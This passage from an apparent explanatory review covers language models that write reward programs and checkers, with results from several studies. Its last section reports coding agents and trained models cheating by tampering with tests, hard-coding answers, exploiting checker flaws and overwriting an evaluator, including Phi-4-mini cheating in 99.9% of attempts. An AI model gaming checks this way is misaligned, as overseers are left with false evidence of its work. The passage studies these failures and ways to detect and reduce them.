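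Extra training explains none of the gain on DoorKey, where one-shot programs reached a success rate of 57.9% even when trained for the full 4,500 episodes. On KeyCorridor, the same extension raised their success rate from 31.2% to 54.8%, which accounts for over 40% of the gain.

To test the feedback, the researchers removed parts of it.

| What the model received for each revision | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
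|---|---|---|
| Code and numbers | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Code, numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Code, numbers, the fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, revising from the numbers alone did not help, and the fixed list accounted for most of the improvement. The effect of the automatic warnings is uncertain on both tasks. On DoorKey, almost all of the 10-point difference between the last two rows comes from a single run, which succeeded 1% of the time without warnings and 100% with them.

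The 86.7% on KeyCorridor may also have been luck. In five smaller experiments with three to five runs each, the same standard procedure averaged between 35% and 71%. In one of them, the success rate rose from 55.2% to 86.8% when the researchers removed the plain-English descriptions of events from the interface. The rise could be chance, but it suggests that people building an interface may not need to write the descriptions.

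In the strictest control, the researchers gave one-shot generation the same help through a new prompt that described the whole interface and warned of common faults from the start. Each comparison used the same first program and the same random seed for training, with and without revision. They repeated this with three language models.

| Model | DoorKey, one-shot | DoorKey, revised | KeyCorridor, one-shot | KeyCorridor, revised |
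|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

With Haiku, the better prompt alone raised one-shot success by about 21 points on each task. Revision had the higher average in five of the six comparisons, but no difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Without the correction, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time.

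The test had too little power for this result to show that revision is useless. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four runs and made no difference to the other six. The test ignores ties, and all four remaining runs would change in the same direction by chance with a probability of 2/2⁴ = 0.125. Multiplying by six for the correction gives 0.75, the value in the paper, so even much larger improvements in those four runs could not have reached significance.

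Generating several programs and keeping the best is a simple alternative to diagnosis. Choosing the best of three one-shot programs by their probes gave 92.3% on DoorKey and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, with the same number of training episodes as the revision procedure. In another test with Haiku and the better prompt, the researchers generated two programs, revised the better one twice without automatic warnings and kept the best of the four. This averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis. None of these differences from diagnosis was statistically clear either.

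### A false alarm for every running robot

The first warning rule failed completely on two tasks in which a simulated cheetah and a one-legged hopper run forward. Both tasks have their own dense reward, but neither defines a success event, so the software recorded a success rate of zero for every agent while the average reward was around 2,000. The rule flagged reward hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 0.2, so it raised a warning after every probe, however well the robot was running. In response, the language model removed useful terms from its programs.

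These revisions affected behaviour less clearly than they affected the code. The cheetah's average return was 2,040 with the revisions and 2,190 with one-shot programs, while the hopper's was 525 with the revisions and 485 with one-shot programs. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

The researchers then replaced the rule for these tasks with one that compares the two halves of a probe and warns if the average return falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. This stopped the false alarms, but average returns of 2,215 and 472 show no clear benefit from revision. The hopper mainly needed more training. It reached 882 with its own reward and 1,600 episodes, the total that the original revision procedure had used.

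The false alarms came from a missing task metric. The language model followed the warnings without checking them, so a person had to notice that "success" meant nothing in these tasks.

### Differences between programs

Revising a reward program can help only if the program caused the failure. To find out how often it does, Wang and colleagues took five generated programs for each task and trained an agent on each program with the same five random seeds, for 25 runs per task. If each program either works with all five seeds or fails with all five, then all the variation in results comes from the programs.

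| Task | Share of variation due to the program | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 96% | 66% to 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% to 90% |
| Reacher | 19% | 0% to 70% |
| Hopper | 7% | 0% to 63% |

The intervals are wide because five programs are a small sample, and only the DoorKey result is clear. On DoorKey, most one-shot programs seem to have worked either almost every time or almost never, judging by the standard deviation of their success rates, which was about 90% of the maximum possible for ten runs with that average. This helps explain why picking the best of three worked so well there, since one good program is enough and a short probe usually identifies it.

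Results from the eight button-pressing programs in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also varied widely, but each program trained only one policy, so part of that variation may come from training.

### Checking the logic before training

A probe finds a fault in a reward only after an agent has trained on that reward. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) look for some faults before training in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*. A language model fills in a template with two conditions for each step of a task, one for being near the relevant object and one for having completed the step. The agent earns reward when a condition becomes true and loses reward when it becomes false. It earns nothing more while the condition stays true, which removes the most obvious form of flooding.

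The Z3 solver then searches for sequences of moves that break the rules. In a puzzle with six rooms, the model defined the first step as complete when the game reported the door as "open". Z3 found that this condition couldn't stay true until the end of the task, because an agent standing in the doorway hides the door and the game then reports −1. The reward function would have penalized the agent for walking through the door it had just opened. Given this failure, the model added −1 to the condition.

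Most of these checks took less than a minute. However, someone has to describe the rules of the environment in logic before the solver can use them. This is feasible for a grid world, but for a simulated robot arm the researchers had to simplify the description. In the six-room puzzle, agents trained with the checked rewards succeeded at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 70% for the alternatives. Much of that advantage came from another part of the method, which blocks actions irrelevant to the current step.

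### Testing a reward on a more capable agent

A probe measures how well an untrained agent learns from a reward, and its length can matter. On KeyCorridor, Wang and colleagues' procedure averaged 40% with probes of 500 episodes and 100% with probes of 800, though with only three runs at each length.

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that the best reward may change as the agent improves. Its method copies a partly trained agent once for each candidate reward, trains each copy briefly on its own reward, and uses the task metric to judge which copy did best. All the copies start with the same skills, so none benefits from a lucky start.

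The main test used three hand-written rewards for opening a cabinet with a robot arm. The researchers repeated each comparison and called the result reliable if the same reward won at least 75% of the time by a clear margin. The table shows the reliable winners and labels two of the rewards A and B.

| Training before the test | 50 updates per copy | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
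| 500 epochs | None | None | None | None |
| 1,000 epochs | None | None | B | B |
| 1,500 epochs | A | A | None | B |
| 2,000 epochs | None | None | None | None |

The first row supports the idea that a weak agent can't reveal which reward is better, but the other rows give it less support. After 1,500 epochs, different rewards reliably won in short and long tests, and after 2,000 epochs no reward reliably won.

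Wu and colleagues also tried changing the reward during training. The best schedule used a dense reward for the first 50 epochs, then switched to one closer to the actual task. Its peak score averaged 0.389 over eight runs, compared with 0.215 for using the second reward throughout. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.305), and in another of their experiments with a switch at epoch 50, the peak averaged only 0.18. The gap in final scores was proportionally larger, at 0.163 against 0.022. When the second reward alone was given extra training equal to the amount used for the comparisons, its peak rose to 0.339 but its final score was still only 0.019.

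The first reliable comparison came at epoch 1,000, so it is unclear how a designer would use the comparisons to choose the switch at epoch 50. Rules that switched rewards automatically during training did much worse, with average peaks between 0.05 and 0.11.

When a language model wrote the rewards, the benefit of the early switch depended on the set of candidates. The average peak rose from 0.211 to 0.639 in a barely filtered set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in a lightly curated one. The method also works best with few candidates. On the cabinet task, the comparisons identified the best reward every time among three or five candidates, but only half the time among ten.

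## Reward programs for training language models

A reward program can also train a language model. The prompt takes the place of the state, the reply is the model's action, and the program scores the finished text. Suppose the instruction is to summarize a project plan in three bullet points, in under 80 words, naming the deadline. If the deadline is 12 June, the program could be:

```python
def three_bullets(text):
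    lines = [line for line in text.splitlines() if line.strip()]
    return len(lines) == 3 and all(line.startswith("- ") for line in lines)

def under_80_words(text):
    return len(text.split()) < 80

def names_deadline(text):
    return "12 June" in text

def reward(text):
    return int(three_bullets(text) and under_80_words(text)
               and names_deadline(text))
```

Nothing here tests whether the bullets are true or useful, and the program also makes mistakes about the things it does test.

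| Reply | Reward | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three bullets that each contain only "12 June" | 1 | The summary is useless |
| Three clear bullets, one with the wrong budget | 1 | The summary is false |
| A good summary that writes "June 12" | 0 | The program expects one date format |
| A good summary with round bullet symbols | 0 | The program expects hyphens |
| A good summary of 78 words | 0 | The three hyphens count as words |

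An engineer can fix the last three problems with a few more lines of code, but the first two require a judgment about what the plan means. Someone also has to supply the right date for every new document.

GRPO, a common training method, has the model write several replies to the same prompt. Each reply's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and two of eight replies pass, the two that pass each score (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7 and the other six each score about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

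### Having a model write the checks

Writing such functions by hand for thousands of instructions would be slow. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, had a language model write them. Their system, AutoIF, works in four steps:

1. People write a few simple instructions, and the model produces many variations of each.
2. For every instruction, the model writes several checking functions and several test cases, which are sample replies marked as passing or failing.
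3. Python runs every function on every test case. A function stays if it gives the expected result on more than half of the cases, and a case stays if more than half of the functions agree with it.
4. The model translates each remaining function back into an instruction. A second model compares this with the original and discards contradictions, which removes about 15%.

The system then attaches the instructions to real user questions and generates replies. A final filter removes combinations that make no sense, such as a request for a news article in two words. Between 26% and 34% of the samples passed this filter, depending on the model used.

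The agreement rule in step 3 can't catch a mistake that most of the functions share. Suppose three functions should check that a reply is under 80 words, but two of them allow exactly 80. A test case that correctly marks an 80-word reply as failing agrees with only one of the three, so the system discards the case and can keep the faulty functions.

Some of the published examples contain errors of this kind. One function meant to check for "under twenty words" accepts 20 words. Another should check that a five-line verse rhymes AABBA, but it compares the last character of each line and looks for AAABB. The verse printed beside it passes because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops.

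Training on the data still improved the small model Qwen2-7B on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check. The model followed all the instructions in a prompt 43.6% of the time before training and 46.6% afterwards. Training on unfiltered data gave a score of 44.4%. The score rose to 59.5% when GPT-4 generated the data instead of Qwen2-72B, although GPT-4 supplied better replies as well as better checks.

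Replies with known correct labels offer a stronger test than the model's own cases, but someone has to provide the labels. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) searches for a small group of Python checks that together reproduce such labels. In the best case, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, by 55 points over the model's first set of checks.

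### How often generated checkers are wrong

Checking an agent's work is harder than checking a word count, because there may be many valid ways to book a flight or fix a bug. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 19 language models the instructions and environments for 222 such tasks and asked them to write a checker for each task. They ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions, both valid and invalid. The invalid ones included attacks designed to exploit gaps in a checker.

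| Model that wrote the checkers | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 13.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, but many checkers rejected invalid solutions only because they rejected everything. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, about a third of the checkers rejected everything, and these caused more than 93% of the wrongful rejections. The other two thirds must therefore have accepted nearly every valid solution.

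With GRPO, a checker that rejects everything gives every reply in the group the same reward, so the task is wasted but the model being trained learns no bad habits from it. Testing the checker on one correct solution per task would easily expose the fault, but the models that wrote the checkers often submitted them without confirming that a correct solution passed.

When models tested the checkers they had written, their tests tended to repeat the same assumptions. In a banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a list of permitted operations and left out a harmless query that the task allowed. Its test solution left out the same query, so the test could not reveal the error. The checker rejected all nine valid solutions. Telling GPT-6-astra to reason for longer made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

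People also make mistakes when they write checkers and answer keys. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their initial 267 tasks because the existing checkers or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of the 45, the software counted skipped tests as passed.

Language models also generate whole training environments. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a model writes tasks for copies of websites, such as sorting apartments by price and naming the cheapest. Each task comes with a program that checks the final state and gives a reward of 0 or 1. The program always gives the same reward for the same state, but that reward may be wrong.

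The environment can also be broken. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in unfiltered generated web environments were possible to complete. Removing faulty environments improved learning, and adding intermediate rewards based on the website's state improved it further.

### RLAR: choosing a reward for each question

Some tasks suit a code check, while others need a learned reward model, a neural network trained to score replies. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a GPT-5 agent to choose between them. The agent starts with a library that contains one general reward model. For each training question, it either picks a suitable tool from the library or adds a new one. It can add a tool by searching the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialized reward model, or by planning up to five possible checks and writing the best one in Python.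 The new tool must pass a basic inspection before it joins the library.

The researchers trained two small language models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best single open reward model | 34.1 | 39.1 |
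| Rewards that people chose for each type of task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

The paper reports gains of 10.4% and 61.9% over the untrained models, but RLAR's lead over the GPT-5 judge is less than 2 points in both cases. RLAR used 24 million tokens and 72 hours of GPU time, compared with 120 million tokens and 288 hours for the judge.

Two mathematics benchmarks account for more than 60% of the gain on Qwen3-8B, and part of that gain may come from better formatting. One of them, GSM8K, requires a particular marker before the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 0 on GSM8K after training with any of three ordinary reward models, because it used the other benchmark's format. A code check for the required marker prevents this.

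The agent found no specialized reward model for 47.4% of tasks that involved filling in missing text, 43.8% of essay tasks and 8.8% of longer conversations, so it used the general model for those. It could use ten of the 21 specialized models it found.

The agent also wrote 118 scripts, of which 94.9% ran, meaning that they returned a number for a made-up example. This is little evidence that the number was sensible. Learned models supplied 96.4% of the rewards, and the general model alone supplied 52.5%. These counts may come from a different mix of tasks than the main experiment, which included no essays. Removing the code-writing tool from the main experiment lowered the mathematics and programming scores considerably. RLAR therefore depends on generated code for some tasks, but for most it automatically chooses among reward models that other people have trained.

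### Code checks and learned judges

A code check takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time and has a rule anyone can read. For example, `len(text.split()) < 80` checks that a text has fewer than 80 words. But a code check covers only what a program can compute. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check of the final answer can give a valid proof and an invented argument the same score.

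A learned judge can assess whether a summary is useful, much as vision-language models judged driving in Gran Turismo 7. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a language model judged whether agents had completed computer tasks and agreed with people in 87 of 100 cases. But every score requires running a model, and people can infer the judge's standards only from its answers.

Judges can also be less accurate where both methods apply. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite a comparison on a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The survey summarizes such errors as

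J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected.

J is the average reward for a correct answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. Here it is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model. In Yin and colleagues' tests, J ranged from 0.11 to 0.62 for generated checkers.

If the errors are random, a low J mainly slows learning. One model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. Another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

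Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In one experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". After training, 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% when the checker did not have this flaw. Learned judges are prone to these errors. Llama-3-70B accepted meaningless replies, such as a single punctuation mark, 80.6% of the time on average, and the stronger model o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time.

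Combining the two methods can limit both computation and risk. One system in the survey uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. For the project summary, code could check length and format first, so that a judge would read only the replies that passed.

### Passing the check without doing the task

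Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, measured how often coding agents cheat when they can see and edit the tests. Of the 154 hard programming problems they used, nine were ambiguous, mostly because the tests rejected some valid answers. They counted tampering with the tests and hard-coding the expected answers as reward hacking, and separately counted shortcuts that work for only some inputs.

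| | GPT-5 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, clear problems | 1 of 145 | 3 of 145 | 1 of 145 |
| Shortcuts, clear problems | 1 of 145 | 30 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
| Passed the visible tests without a real solution, clear problems | 1 of 145 | 7 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
| Reward hacking, ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

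On the clear problems, cheating was rare and usually unsuccessful. It was far more common when the tests were wrong, although nine problems are too few for a precise rate. A faulty checker can therefore withhold rewards for good work, and it may also leave cheating as the only way to pass.

Hidden tests were a mediocre detector of reward hacking. Of the fourteen solutions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, seven were reward hacking, three were shortcuts and four were honest mistakes. Three more shortcuts passed every test. GPT-5 did better as a judge, with one false alarm and no known misses on the clear problems, and two false alarms and two misses on the ambiguous ones. People mainly reviewed solutions that some detector had flagged, so they may have missed other cases.

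How often models cheat depends heavily on the environment. Gabor and colleagues cite tests by the research group METR in which the model o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in late 2025 that some leading models cheated in most cases on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 benchmark of tasks that involve using software tools, in which 13 frontier models exploited the checkers at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Making the checkers harder to exploit cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. Detection was less successful in another study they cite, where a language model looking for cheating by coding agents scored 0.63 out of 1 when it could compare ten attempts, up from 0.45.

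These rates are for finished models. During training, even rare cheating can spread, because GRPO rewards a success more strongly when the other replies fail. If only one of eight replies passes, and it passes by cheating, it scores about 2.6, compared with about 1.7 each when two replies pass honestly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end of training, it cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. When the researchers reduced the reward for attempts in which the model's internal activity resembled cheating, it cheated in 24.9% of attempts and solved 12.0% of the problems.
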